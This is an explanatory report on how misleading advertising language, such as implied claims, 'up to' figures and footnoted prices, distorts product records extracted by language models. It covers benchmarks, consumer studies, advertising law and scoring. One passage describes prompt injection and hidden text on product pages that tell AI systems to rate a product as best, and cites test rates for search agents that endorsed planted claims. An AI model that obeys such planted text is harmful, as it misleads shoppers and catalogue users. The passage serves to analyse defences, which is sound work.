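# How deceptive advertising language affects information extraction by language models

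## What does a language model do when it extracts information from an advertisement?

Information extraction turns free text into a record with labelled fields that a computer can sort, search and compare. Companies increasingly use large language models, programs that learn from huge collections of text to predict how a passage continues, to do this work. The input is often a product page or advertisement, and some of these are worded to mislead readers without stating anything false. If a model enters the implied false claim in a product catalogue, the error goes beyond one shopper's bad purchase and reaches every shopper and program that uses the catalogue.

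### From the text to the record

Take an invented advertisement, and an honest one:

> The Tarn K2 kettle holds 1.7 litres and boils a full load in about four minutes. It uses 10% less electricity per boil than our K1. It costs £34.99 at Harbour Home.

An extraction system might look for entities (named things such as a brand, product or company), attributes (properties of an entity that take a value) and claims (statements that the advertisement makes or suggests about an entity). A good record of the kettle would look like this:

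| Target | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | Brand | Tarn |
| Entity | Product | K2 kettle |
| Entity | Retailer | Harbour Home |
| Attribute | Capacity | 1.7 litres |
| Attribute | Price | £34.99 |
| Attribute | Colour | blank, since the text gives none |
| Claim | Boiling time | boils a full load in about four minutes |
| Claim | Electricity use | uses 10% less per boil than the K1 |

Whoever designs the record decides what counts as an attribute and what counts as a claim. Boiling time could also be a numeric field holding "4 minutes", which would omit "about" and "a full load".

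Before a model receives the text of an advertisement, someone has to choose the list of fields to fill in, called the schema. At Amazon, a model does this too. *Scaling E-Commerce Attribute Extraction with Parallel Decoding* (Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a large model reads sample listings in each product category and proposes the attributes that matter to buyers, each with a data type and, where possible, a list of permitted values. For coffee makers, these include brew type (five options, from manual to pod), pump pressure in bars and tank capacity in ounces. One sample record has "Semi-Automatic", "15 bars" and "67 oz". The shared schema makes any two coffee makers comparable, but it has no obvious place for a qualifier. A machine sold as reaching "up to 15 bars" would probably get the same entry as one that holds 15 bars throughout.

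The model then receives a text called the prompt. *Self-Refinement Strategies for LLM-based Product Attribute Value Extraction* (Brinkmann and Bizer, 2025) includes a complete prompt for a vitamin listing. It names four fields (brand, supplement type, dosage, net content), with instructions to answer in JSON, a plain-text format that pairs names with values, and to write "n/a" for anything missing. The product title follows: NOW Supplements, vitamin A from fish liver oil, 25,000 IU, "Essential Nutrition", 250 softgels. The correct record contains the brand, the vitamin, the dose and the count. It omits "Essential Nutrition", a sales phrase that fits none of the four fields.

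The model then writes the record one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In the usual procedure each value $v_n$ depends on the prompt $p$ and on the values already written:

$$P(v_1,\dots,v_N \mid p) = \prod_{n=1}^{N} P(v_n \mid p, v_1,\dots,v_{n-1})$$

A mistake in an early field can therefore carry over into later ones. Glavas, Vedula and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Autoregressive Chain*, removed that dependence by having the model fill every field in parallel from the prompt alone. With fine-tuned models, accuracy fell by less than 1% on average on one test set and rose by 4.5% on another. Extracting one field of an ordinary listing correctly seems to depend little on the other fields, so a misleading phrase about boiling time need not lead to an error in the price.

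Instructions differ on how much the model may infer. Some require the exact words of the listing or a marker for "no value", but strict copying misses many values. In *TACLR*, Su, Zou and colleagues (2025) sorted the fields in a test set from Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. The listing contained the standard value word for word in 15.2% of fields, and the seller had phrased it differently or only implied it in 27.2%. The remaining 57.6% had no value to find, so the correct answer was to leave the field empty. But a useful system also has to infer some values. Vedula and colleagues reviewed values that their automated judge had flagged as unsupported and found that about half were reasonable inferences, such as "plastic" from "BPA-free". Deceptive wording exploits this tendency to infer by inviting a false inference.

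Claims need stricter rules than attributes because a claim can lose its meaning if one word is dropped. *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that answer financial questions, provides a workable set. Each claim makes one assertion and points to the shortest stretch of text that states it. A numerical claim names the entity, the measure and the value, and keeps any unit, currency or period. All material qualifiers stay in. The extractor leaves out opinions and predictions and does not judge whether a claim is true. The rule against judging truth also applies to advertising. A record of the kettle's claims shows what Tarn asserts, so it can be correct even if the kettle takes six minutes to boil.

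### Precision, recall and F1

To score a record, researchers compare it with a reference answer, which usually comes from human annotators. Suppose the reference covers 100 fields, 60 with a value and 40 blank. The model gets 42 of the 60 right, enters a wrong value in 6 and leaves 12 empty. Of the 40 blanks it leaves 36 alone and fills 4 with something the text does not support. Precision is the share of the model's entries that are right. Recall is the share of the reference values that the model found:

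$$P = \frac{42}{42+6+4} \approx 0.81 \qquad R = \frac{42}{42+6+12} = 0.70$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, which comes to 0.75 here. A wrong value counts as both a false entry and a missed value. The 36 correct blanks don't count toward precision or recall, but they do count toward plain accuracy, which is 78% for the same answers.

Two models with similar F1 scores can make different kinds of errors. *AutoPKG* (2026) reports results on noisy marketplace listings with pictures, where Qwen3-VL-32B had a precision of 0.483 and a recall of 0.591 (F1 0.531), while Gemma-3-27B had a precision of 0.688 and a recall of 0.420 (F1 0.521). Qwen's profile looks riskier for advertising, since a model that fills fields freely is more likely to supply a value that the seller hinted at but never stated. F1 also doesn't measure whom an error favours, so a price recorded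 too low counts the same as one recorded too high.

### Who relies on the records

Online shops are the largest users. Vedula and colleagues ran their system over hundreds of millions of products in two marketplaces. The results go into an internal knowledge base used to compare products, fill gaps in listings and support search and recommendation. *TRACE* (Kumar, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the delivery company DoorDash has filled in attributes for 31 million products. Showing those attributes on product pages raised completed purchases by 0.48% in a five-week randomised experiment. Kumar and colleagues point out that a wrong entry can mislead shoppers, which can be serious when it concerns allergens or dietary restrictions.

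Shopping assistants and AI search agents, a newer group of users, may draw on such a catalogue or read the seller's page directly. When they read the page directly, extraction is a hidden step between reading the page and making a recommendation.

Compliance teams mostly need models to extract the claims, because they have to identify a claim before they can check it. In *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026), models extract a company's promises from stock-market filings, then look in later filings for evidence that the company followed through. The European Commission plans to require a digital product passport from 2027, starting with batteries. *Enhancing Generative Information Extraction with Two-step Validation* (Hsu, Abou Baker and Handmann, 2026) presents a tool that would help companies fill in the materials, components and manufacturing details the passport requires,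 using descriptions they already have. The UK's advertising regulator runs a monitoring system that screens advertisements directly.

### How accurate is extraction from ordinary text?

Published figures differ widely, and much of the spread comes from the set-up.

Language models extract information well from short product titles when they are given worked examples or further training. Brinkmann and Bizer tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on two collections of English product titles, OA-Mine and AE-110k. With only an instruction, it reached an F1 of 0.69 on OA-Mine and 0.64 on AE-110k. Adding ten worked examples to each prompt raised these scores to 0.79 and 0.84, and fine-tuning (further training on labelled titles) raised them to 0.83 and 0.85. The open models that Glavas and colleagues fine-tuned, some of them small, scored similarly, with 0.85 to 0.89 on OA-Mine and 0.78 to 0.85 on AE-110k.

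Scores on MAVE, a much larger collection of Amazon listings, are far lower. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested ten 2026 models, including Opus 5, GPT 5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on one listing and one attribute at a time, without examples. The models had to copy the value exactly or mark it as absent, and their F1 scores ranged from 0.426 to 0.510. Part of the shortfall comes from the answer key rather than from models misreading the listings. *Beyond Exact Match* (Dwivedi and Soni, 2026) tested two cheaper models on a sample of MAVE and found that the same answers scored about 0.50 under exact matching and 0.62 when near matches such as "100% cotton" for "Cotton" counted.

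Results from the companies' own systems are closer to practical use. In Vedula and colleagues' evaluation, an automated judge and human reviewers each found about 85% of the fields correct. By the judge's count, 52% of all fields were correctly filled in and 33% were correctly left blank. DoorDash's system was 98.2% accurate on the grocery and alcohol values it proposed, but it proposed values for only 74.7% of the fields and abstained on the rest. It also used product images and the web, so the 98.2% is weak evidence of how accurate it would be with text alone.

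Average scores hide large differences between fields. In Dwivedi and Soni's test, both models had a perfect score on brand, about 0.64 on colour, and only 0.4 or slightly more on size and material. Scores were lowest for electronics, which Dwivedi and Soni attribute to sellers leaving out sizes and materials in favour of marketing language about features. Hsu and colleagues also consider component, material and manufacturer hard to extract, because product descriptions tend to express them weakly. Across their six fields, the best open model had an F1 of 0.73 on Amazon descriptions and 0.50 on a second set of shop texts. Extraction is therefore weakest where the seller has been vague, even when the seller doesn't intend to deceive.

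Models may also have to work out which attributes a text contains without a schema. Sabeh, Kacimi and colleagues (2024) tested three small open models on this task in *Exploring Large Language Models for Product Attribute Value Identification*, and the best F1 without labelled examples was 0.334. Claims are harder to extract, at least from long documents. In *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?*, no model reached 18% precision when it had to find claims in full filings, and the highest F1 was 0.276. The same models were much better at sorting claims that someone had already picked out. Filings are far longer than advertisements, so models would probably do better on a few lines of sales copy. Still, these results suggest that a model that extracts attributes well may not extract claims well.

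A study of deception has to measure its baseline by running the same system on honest text, with the same fields and scoring rule. These test sets consist largely of real sellers' listings, so misleading wording may already have lowered the "ordinary" scores somewhat.

### Deceptive wording, noise, prompt injection and hidden text

Deceptive wording is chosen to give readers or models a false belief, whether or not any sentence is false. Harbour Home would be using deceptive wording if it advertised the kettle at "from £34.99" when that price applied only to a smaller version. Wrong records also have other causes, which call for different remedies.

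The most common noise in advertisements is accidental. Sellers forget fields, paste in the wrong specification or write "30 oz" in one place and "thirty ounces" in another. Su and colleagues describe the values that sellers supply as often incomplete or inaccurate, especially on second-hand platforms. But a careless seller is about as likely to understate a capacity as to overstate it, whereas deceptive wording biases the extracted record in the advertiser's favour.

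Prompt injection is text planted in a document to give the model instructions, such as a line on the kettle page directing any AI system to record the product as best in its class. That line gives a human shopper no information about the kettle. Deceptive wording describes the product without giving commands, and if it misleads the model, it does so through the model's ordinary interpretation of the description.

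Hidden text differs from both because it is defined by its location rather than its content. A web page can carry text that browsers never display, in comments, invisible characters or elements with display turned off, and a model that processes the page's code may still receive it. *AgentLSD* (2026), a test of AI security agents, treats location and content separately. Some of its traps give instructions and others fabricate evidence, and both kinds can appear in visible or hidden parts of a page. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*, an article on a paper about traps for AI agents, makes a similar distinction between instructions buried in a page's code and emotionally charged or authoritative-sounding content.

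The distinction also appears in test results. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026) tested whether AI search agents would endorse a planted product claim, such as that a supplement called GlucoBalance Pro is clinically proven to manage blood sugar. In one of three test conditions, hidden instructions succeeded against Gemini-3-Flash in 2.3% of trials, while a hidden false statement succeeded in 18.2%. This gap appeared in only one model and condition; elsewhere both kinds of hidden text succeeded in 2.3% of trials or fewer. Still, a model that ignores planted commands may accept planted false claims. A filter that removes hidden text and commands would also miss the kettle's "from £34.99", which is visible and literally true.

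## How can an advertisement mislead through its wording?

Readers take more from a text than its words state. Someone who reads that a kettle boils a full load in about four minutes assumes that the water started out cold, and is usually right. Advertisers can exploit the same habit to create a belief that they never put into words. Here is a second invented advertisement, for a sleep supplement:

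> Clinically tested LumaSleep. Fall asleep up to 50% faster.\* No. 1 with sleep experts. From £9 a month.\*\*
>
> \*Versus no supplement; pilot study, 24 adults. \*\*First month of a 12-month plan, then £24.

Even if every statement in the LumaSleep advertisement is true, a hurried reader may still come away believing that a trial showed the product works, that users typically fall asleep in half the time, that specialists prefer it to rival products and that it costs £9 a month.

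### Assertion, implicature and presupposition

The philosopher H. P. Grice coined the word "implicature" for something a speaker suggests without stating it. *Conversational Implicatures* (Unger and Buschmeier, 2025) gives an example in which Peter offers Mary coffee, and she replies that she doesn't want energizing drinks at this time of day. Mary speaks only of energizing drinks in general, but Peter adds the premise that coffee is one of them and concludes that she is declining his offer.

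Grice's explanation was that listeners expect speakers to cooperate. Marcu (1994), in *A Formalism and an Algorithm for Computing Pragmatic Inferences and Detecting Infelicities*, lists the maxims that Grice thought people follow by default: be truthful and have evidence (quality), give as much information as the conversation needs (quantity), be relevant (relation), and be clear, brief and orderly (manner). A reader who applies them to "clinically tested" might reason that the seller would mention a test only if it were relevant to buying, and that a failed test would be no reason to buy, so LumaSleep must have passed. The advertiser has claimed only that a test took place, and the reader has inferred the result.

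A speaker can usually withdraw an implicature without self-contradiction, as in Marcu's example, "Jane has three exams this term; in fact, she has four." We can therefore check whether a phrase asserts a claim or only implies it by adding a denial of the claim. "LumaSleep is clinically tested, and the test found no benefit" is consistent, so "clinically tested" does not assert a benefit. The sentence would contradict itself if "proven" replaced "tested".

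The same maxims can lead a suspicious reader to the opposite conclusion. Marcu describes scales of words, such as "all, most, many, some, few", where using a weaker word suggests that the stronger ones don't apply. By that logic, a seller with proof would have written "proven". Which inference people draw seems to depend on trust. In two experiments that Ritchie reported in *Giving advertisers the benefit of the doubt* (2004), implied claims were normally as persuasive as stated ones. When Ritchie first made participants suspicious of marketers in general, implied claims led to less favourable beliefs about the product than stated ones did.

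A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted. "John regrets that Mary came to the party" presupposes that Mary came, and so does "John does not regret that Mary came to the party". LumaSleep's makers could write "Find out why sleep experts choose LumaSleep", which takes the experts' choice for granted. Even the word "the" can create a presupposition. Harris, in *Cognitive Psychology and Applied Linguistics*, recounts an experiment in which the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus showed people a film of an accident and then questioned them about it. The film showed no broken headlight, but more people reported one when asked about "the broken headlight" than when asked about "a broken headlight".

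Presuppositions are harder to disown than implicatures. Advertisers can't invite people to find out why experts choose a product and then add that no expert has chosen it without contradicting themselves. For information extraction, a presupposed claim, though not stated outright, is therefore closer to an asserted claim than an implicature is.

Television advertisers of the 1970s and 1980s relied heavily on indirect claims. The linguist Michael Geis studied about 800 American commercials from 1978 to 1981 and published the results in 1982. Schmidt and Kess, in *Persuasive Language in Advertising and Televangelism*, consider the main finding to be that advertisers would rather invite viewers to infer a product's merits than assert them. Geis suggested that advertisers did this because a literally defensible sentence protected them from prosecution and because viewers are less likely to dispute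 a claim that nobody has openly made. He counted presuppositions and even logical consequences as implications, so advertisers could not have disowned some of these indirect claims.

### What consumers take away

Starting in the 1970s, the psychologist Richard Harris and colleagues tested whether people distinguish implied claims from asserted ones. Students typically heard 24 short commercials for fictitious products, 12 asserting a claim and 12 implying it. The asserting version of one commercial said that taking Eradicold Pills as directed "will get you through a whole winter without colds". The implying version gave listeners two separate commands, to get through the winter without colds and to take Eradicold Pills. The students then rated 48 sentences from 1 (false) to 5 (true), including one stating that people who take the pills as directed will have no colds this winter. Harris reports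 that students often remembered the implied claims as facts and could not tell which kind they had heard.

*An Experimental Test of the Relationship of Advertising Language to the Strength...* (Harris, McCoy and colleagues, 1987) reports a later experiment in which 103 students read a story about a driver who encounters 16 slogans on billboards and the radio. Eight slogans asserted a claim ("Eradicold cures the flu") and eight only implied one ("Eradicold fights the flu"). A multiple-choice test then offered two asserted and two implied wordings for each slogan. Students picked an asserted wording for 45% of the implied slogans and an implied wording for 33% of the asserted ones. The errors favoured the advertiser, but only moderately, since students also weakened a third of the strong claims. Another 35 students who took the test without any intervening tasks showed much the same pattern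 (43% against 29%), so delay doesn't explain it.

People may also make such errors because of what they expect from advertisements, whatever the wording. In *Clinically studied or clinically proven?*, Murphy, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) showed 316 adults a real magazine advertisement for a brain supplement for one minute. Depending on the version, its ingredients were "clinically studied", "clinically proven" or neither. Among people who saw "studied", 49% later chose an answer containing "proven" and only 39% chose one containing "studied". The word "studied" may not have caused this error, because 50% of the people who saw neither phrase also chose "proven", apparently filling a gap in memory with what supplement advertisements usually claim. The answer options were also in the same order for everyone, which may have affected the choices. If the same holds for LumaSleep, "clinically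 tested" may add little to what people already expect advertisements for such products to claim.

A language model can refer to the advertisement while it extracts information, so studies that measure beliefs are a closer comparison than studies that measure memory. In *Deception by implication*, Burke, DeSarbo and colleagues (1988) generated advertisements for hypothetical ibuprofen brands and compared questionable claims about an attribute with true information and with no information about it. Claims that were literally true but implied too much increased false beliefs about the brand and intentions to buy it. Versions with a qualifier did so to a lesser extent. Because it included the comparison with no information, this study is better evidence that wording itself can mislead than the memory tests are. In *The Impact of Direct and Implied Claims in Advertising*, Gupta (2025) found that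 people identified implied claims less accurately and more slowly than direct ones.

Asking about an advertisement can also prompt people to infer claims it doesn't state. Johar (1995), in *Consumer Involvement and Deception from Implied Advertising Claims*, argues that less involved consumers may complete an unfinished claim only when a researcher asks about it, which makes the advertisement look more deceptive than it was. An extraction schema also consists of questions, so a field labelled "health benefit" might prompt a model to infer a benefit the advertisement doesn't state.

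Practice helped people distinguish asserted from implied claims more than warnings did. Harris describes training sessions in which students learned the misleading constructions and identified them in sample advertisements, each answering aloud at least once. These students later distinguished the two kinds of claims better than a control group. Students who only read or heard instructions about the pitfalls did no better than students with no training.

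### The devices and the fields they corrupt

Searleman and Carter (1988), in *The effectiveness of different types of pragmatic implications found in commercials*, played 16 commercials to 40 students and found that four types of implication differed in how effectively they misled. These types also cause errors in different parts of a record, which is another reason to treat them separately.

| Device | Example | Field | Likely wrong entry |
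|---|---|---|---|
| "Up to" | LumaSleep: "up to 50% faster" | Size of effect | 50% faster |
| "From" | LumaSleep: "From £9 a month" | Price | £9 a month |
| Missing comparator | "Gets shirts 30% whiter" | Performance | 30% whiter than other brands |
| Weak verb | "Helps relieve joint pain" | Benefit | Relieves joint pain |
| Borrowed authority | LumaSleep: "Clinically tested", "No. 1 with sleep experts" | Evidence, endorsement | Clinically proven, endorsed by sleep experts |
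| Vague green term | "Eco-friendly packaging" | Recyclable | Yes |
| Condition in a footnote | LumaSleep: "12-month plan" | Minimum term | One month |
| "Compatible with" another brand | "Capsules compatible with Brewmont machines" | Brand | Brewmont |
| Outright falsehood | "100% cotton" on a polyester shirt | Material | Cotton |

"Up to" gives only a maximum, so LumaSleep's claim could be true if one of the 24 adults fell asleep 50% faster and the other 23 noticed no difference. "50% faster" is also ambiguous. For someone who normally takes 30 minutes to fall asleep, it could mean 15 minutes, or 20 minutes if it means one and a half times the speed. "From" gives only a minimum price, and LumaSleep's buyers pay that £9 only once. If the £24 is monthly, the first year costs £9 + 11 × £24 = £273, whereas a catalogue entry of "£9 a month" implies £108.

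A comparative claim that names no comparator is nearly impossible to falsify. Harris gives the example of a detergent that "will make your clothes cleaner", which would still be true if the alternative were washing them with coal dust. Readers tend to supply "than other brands" themselves. LumaSleep's comparator appears only in the footnote, and it is weak. If the comparison group took nothing, the study can't separate the effect of the ingredients from the effect of expecting to sleep better.

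Weak verbs such as "helps", "fights" and "supports" commit the advertiser to very little. A toothpaste can fight cavities without preventing one. Modal verbs weaken claims in the same way, and Schmidt and Kess report that "may" and "might" were common in the commercials Geis studied. Structured records are especially likely to lose such words, because a benefit field usually takes a short noun phrase such as "cavity protection", which omits the verb that limited the claim.

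An advertisement can borrow the prestige of science or a profession. "Clinically tested" leaves out the result of the test, and "No. 1 with sleep experts" leaves out who the experts are, how many answered and what the ranking measured. Harris points out that "75% of the doctors recommend our brand" could be based on four doctors, all related to the manufacturer. A model extracting entities may also list "sleep experts" as an organisation when it looks for a certifying body. A brand name can also advertise the product, as Geis noted of the deodorant Soft & Dri. "LumaSleep" suggests good sleep before the advertisement makes any other claim, and an extractor has to copy the name into the brand field unchanged.

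Moving a condition into a footnote misleads people who don't read closely. Johar found that inconspicuous qualifications deceived only the less involved consumers, since avoiding the error takes detailed reading. A language model can process every word in its prompt, but the prompt may not include the footnote. Software that splits a page into pieces, or removes small print as clutter, can separate "From £9 a month" from the footnote about the 12-month plan before the text reaches the model.

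The phrase "compatible with" can mislead because it introduces another company's brand, which is usually better known than the seller's. If an extractor reads an advertisement for capsules "compatible with Brewmont" and records Brewmont as their brand, the capsules will appear in searches for genuine Brewmont products. A subtler error is to record that Brewmont approved the capsules, when it may not have.

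An advertisement can mislead by stating something false, which requires no inference from the reader. If LumaSleep were advertised as "clinically tested" but nobody had ever tested it, a correct record of the advertisement's claims would still include "clinically tested". A system couldn't detect the lie from the wording alone and would need evidence from outside the advertisement.

### Where the law draws the line

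People disagree about whether a true statement with a false implicature counts as a lie, and Weissman and Terkourafi (2018) investigate the question experimentally in *Are false implicatures lies?* The question mostly doesn't matter in advertising law, where the test is what the audience is likely to believe.

Under the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC)'s *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), an advertisement is deceptive if it contains a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances on a material point, meaning one likely to affect what they choose or do. The FTC doesn't have to show that anyone was actually deceived. When an advertisement targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how it would affect a reasonable member of that group.

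The FTC judges an advertisement by the "net impression" of the whole, so it can act against implied claims as well as explicit ones. It can often identify implied claims from the advertisement alone, by looking at how phrases are placed next to each other. Otherwise, it requires outside evidence of how consumers understand the text. If reasonable consumers could take two meanings from a claim and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. The statement quotes an earlier description of the method as looking at "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". An extraction schema has separate fields, which encourages a model to treat each part of the advertisement separately.

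Sellers aren't responsible for every misunderstanding. The FTC's example is "Danish pastry", which remains a lawful description even if a few people think it all comes from Denmark. But fine print may not correct a misleading headline, because reasonable consumers may read only the headline. The FTC also presumes that claims about cost and effectiveness are material. By these standards, the £9 price is probably the riskiest part of LumaSleep's advertisement.

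Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, formally *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), a practice is misleading if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer, "even if the information is factually correct", and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Leaving out important information can also breach the directive, and an annex lists practices that are always unfair.

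An amendment, *Directive (EU) 2024/825 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), added stricter rules on environmental claims. They took effect on 27 September 2026, according to Clancy's *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law* (2026). According to the EU Retail Platform, an official website for the retail sector, the amendment targets labels such as "eco-friendly" and "biodegradable" when no recognised environmental performance supports them. It also restricts sustainability labels not based on proper certification.

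This part of EU law depends much more on specific words than the general test does. CosmeticOBS, an information service for the cosmetics industry, notes that a generic claim must be explicit, so a green background or a picture of a tree doesn't count as one. Such imagery could still contribute to a misleading overall presentation. A claim also doesn't count as generic if the seller specifies it clearly and prominently on the same medium, such as the same package or page. However, Gros (2026) reported in August in *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* that companies would have no clear way to show that their environmental claims were true.

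The UK moved its version of the EU rules into the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, whose provisions on unfair practices took effect in April 2025. The Act still covers presentation that is likely to deceive the average consumer. It also lets the Competition and Markets Authority decide that a company has broken the rules and fine it without first going to court. The EU's green amendment isn't part of the UK rules, but British companies that sell to EU consumers have to comply with it. Wong (2026), in *EmpCo*, urges UK businesses to take note.

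All three systems allow some puffery, vague praise that the law treats as opinion. The FTC generally doesn't pursue obvious exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously, or subjective claims about taste, feel or smell. The EU directive likewise permits exaggerated statements that advertisers don't mean literally. Whether a phrase counts as puffery depends on context. One seller argued that calling a television antenna an "electronic miracle" was puffery. The FTC disagreed, because the phrase appeared among grossly exaggerated claims and made them more believable.

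"The sweetest sleep under the stars" would probably be safe for LumaSleep. "No. 1 with sleep experts" is riskier because it suggests a ranking that somebody could check. An extractor that leaves out opinions also has to separate puffery from checkable claims. If it treats "No. 1 with sleep experts" as puffery, the record will omit a claim that a regulator might want to investigate.

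## What is the correct record of a misleading advertisement, and how is robustness measured?

A price-comparison site and a regulator would want different records of the LumaSleep advertisement. The site needs to know that the first year costs £273. The regulator also needs to know that a hurried reader would expect it to cost £108. Evaluators have to decide which of these facts belong in the answer key before they can count a model's errors.

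### Three possible answer keys

An answer key could contain only what the advertisement asserts. For LumaSleep, it would include "clinically tested" and "up to 50% faster", but nothing about whether the product works. This standard suits product catalogues and also compliance teams that need an advertiser's exact claims.

Trained annotators can consistently judge what a text presents as having happened, at least in news reports. *Did It Happen?* (de Marneffe, Manning and Potts, 2012) describes FactBank, a collection of news reports in which annotators marked whether each event had happened according to the text. They had to ignore their own knowledge and the credibility of the source. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

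But a record can be correct by this standard and still mislead. A shopper who sees "clinically tested" in a catalogue will probably draw the same conclusion as someone who reads it in the advertisement, and the catalogue may not show the footnote.

The answer key could instead contain what a typical reader would take away from the advertisement. This is close to the "net impression" that the FTC judges, and it suits regulators and researchers who want to predict what consumers will believe. It also produces very different labels. De Marneffe and colleagues had ten crowdworkers judge each of 642 FactBank events without telling them to stick to the text. Kappa fell to 0.53, probably in part because the instructions were looser. Many disagreements were only about degrees of certainty, since kappa rose to 0.66 when the labels were reduced to positive, negative and unknown.

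At least six of the ten readers agreed on 500 of the events. FactBank's annotators had marked 156 of these as unknown, often because the text only reported what somebody said about them. The readers' majority took 94 of the 156 as certain and left 21 as unknown. For example, when a company said its finance chief had resigned, all ten readers accepted that he had. That inference is sensible for a resignation, but a company has more reason to flatter itself in an advertisement, where every sentence is also the company's own statement.

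Readers were also divided on about a quarter of the 642 events, with at least three votes for each of two labels. De Marneffe and colleagues concluded that such cases have no single correct label and that researchers should instead model the whole spread of answers. For LumaSleep, that would mean surveying readers to record what share of them believe a trial showed the product works. The survey would also pick up beliefs that didn't come from the wording, like those in Murphy and colleagues' experiment. A shop that used this answer key for its catalogue would publish the false belief as a fact about the product.

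A third option is to record asserted and implied claims in separate fields. Havaldar, Alvari and colleagues (2025), in *Entailed Between the Lines*, built a dataset with a similar division. In one example, a cashier asks Alex whether he brought a bag, and Alex says he needs to buy one. The text explicitly supports "Alex needs to purchase a bag" and implies "The grocery store does not provide free bags". Annotators who separated explicit from implied statements in older datasets reached a kappa of 0.77, so people can make the distinction fairly reliably.

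Havaldar and colleagues' definition of an implied statement would need to change for advertising, because it covers only statements that are definitely correct given the text. "LumaSleep works" doesn't meet that test, so it would get the label "neutral", the same as a guess about the colour of the bottle. An advertising record needs a category for claims that readers are likely to infer even though the ad doesn't entail them.

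It is usually best to record asserted and implied claims in separate fields. A shop can then use only the asserted claims, and a regulator can compare them with the implied ones. Because an advertisement can imply any number of things, annotators need a rule about which inferences to record, such as only those about cost, effectiveness and endorsements. Separate fields also don't help if a later program merges them.

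### Agreement about real advertisements

Annotators of environmental claims agree well on some questions and hardly at all on others. *Detecting Greenwashing* (Calamai, Balalau and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 61 studies, compares agreement using Krippendorff's alpha, which also runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha was 0.82 when annotators decided whether a marketing tweet contained a green claim, and 0.47 when they did the same for paragraphs of company reports. Calamai and colleagues suggest that tweets may be easier to understand and more self-contained. Most advertisements probably resemble the tweets in this respect.

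Annotators agreed little (alpha = 0.17) when deciding whether a paragraph from a report was specific or vague. This is worrying for extraction, because an extractor makes a similar decision whenever it keeps a phrase as a claim or drops it as puffery. Calamai and colleagues also found that no dataset of verified greenwashing exists, and they recommend building one from outside judgments such as regulatory records. A regulator's ruling could provide the correct value for the implied field, since the regulator has to identify the misleading impression.

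Annotators disagree even when they are asked to label only factual statements. For *Auto-AdvER*, Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2024) collected 605 British car advertisements and set out to label only factual statements, sorting them into the car's condition, its history and the extras offered with the sale. Three annotators labelled 113 of the advertisements. Their average pairwise F1, which treats one annotator's labels as the answer key for another's, was 0.78. The two annotators most familiar with the task reached 0.88 with each other, but each reached only 0.73 with the third, who had joined late and was not an expert on cars.

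Those two annotators rarely disagreed about categories. They marked exactly the same words 586 times and gave them different labels in only seven of those cases. Six of the seven concerned servicing or the MOT, Britain's annual roadworthiness test. "12 months MOT" can describe a certificate the car already has or a test the dealer promises to arrange, and it appears in the dataset six times with each label. More often, annotators disagreed about where a claim began and ended. Ventirozos and colleagues partly blame the adjectives in dealers' offers, which made it hard to tell what was factual enough to include.

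If careful people score 0.78 against one another, a model that scores 0.78 against one of them may be doing as well as can be measured with that person's answers. A study of deceptive wording should therefore report human agreement separately for each field.

### Scoring the LumaSleep record

The correct record of LumaSleep's asserted claims has nine fields. Suppose that a naive extractor fills in four of them.

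| Field | Correct entry | Naive entry |
|---|---|---|
| Brand | LumaSleep | LumaSleep |
| First-month price | £9 | £9 a month |
| Later price | £24 a month | (missing) |
| Minimum term | 12 months | (missing) |
| Effect | up to 50% faster | 50% faster |
| Comparator | no supplement | (missing) |
| Evidence | pilot study, 24 adults | clinically proven |
| Basis for "No. 1" | none given | (missing) |
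| Test result | none stated | (missing) |

Under strict scoring only the brand is right. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/9, and

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{9}}{\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}} = \frac{2}{13} \approx 0.15$$

A string-matching scorer would also accept "£9 a month", because it contains "£9", and "50% faster", because those words appear in the correct entry. Precision rises to 3/4, recall to 3/9 and F1 to 6/13, or about 0.46. Ventirozos and colleagues use a compromise common in this field, giving half credit for a partial match, which results in an F1 of 4/13, or about 0.31.

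The choice of answer key matters even more. Suppose a survey found that typical readers took away five things: the brand, a price of £9 a month, an effect of 50%, clinical proof and a preference among sleep experts. The naive record contains four of the five and nothing else, so its F1 against readers' beliefs would be 0.89, even though it is nearly worthless as a record of what LumaSleep asserted.

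The last two rows of the table need an explicit entry because "none stated" is more informative to a buyer than a blank. In *VAREX* (2026), a test of extraction from documents, models write "null" for a missing field. Under that rule, the naive extractor would get credit for leaving "test result" empty, even if it had never detected that the result was missing. If these two fields counted as ordinary blanks, the reference would have seven values and the strict F1 would rise slightly, to 0.18.

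F1 also weights all fields equally. A system that got everything right except the later price would have an F1 of 0.89, but anyone who used its record to work out a year's cost could be wrong by £165.

### The scoring method can matter more than the model

The gap between 0.15 and 0.46 comes from an invented example, but the scoring method also mattered more than the model in the test that Dwivedi and Soni ran on real listings. Across 6,400 answers, approximate matching raised F1 by 0.121 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.109 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two models differed from each other by only 0.005 under approximate matching, and the choice of prompt changed F1 by at most 0.024. The scoring method therefore made about 23 times as much difference as the model. (The abstract gives the ratio as five, which is actually the ratio to the effect of the prompt.)

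Both models were cheap and similar in ability, so a small gap between them isn't surprising. Sonthalia and colleagues tested ten 2026 models on the same collection under exact matching, and those models differed by up to 0.084, which is still less than the effect of the scoring method.

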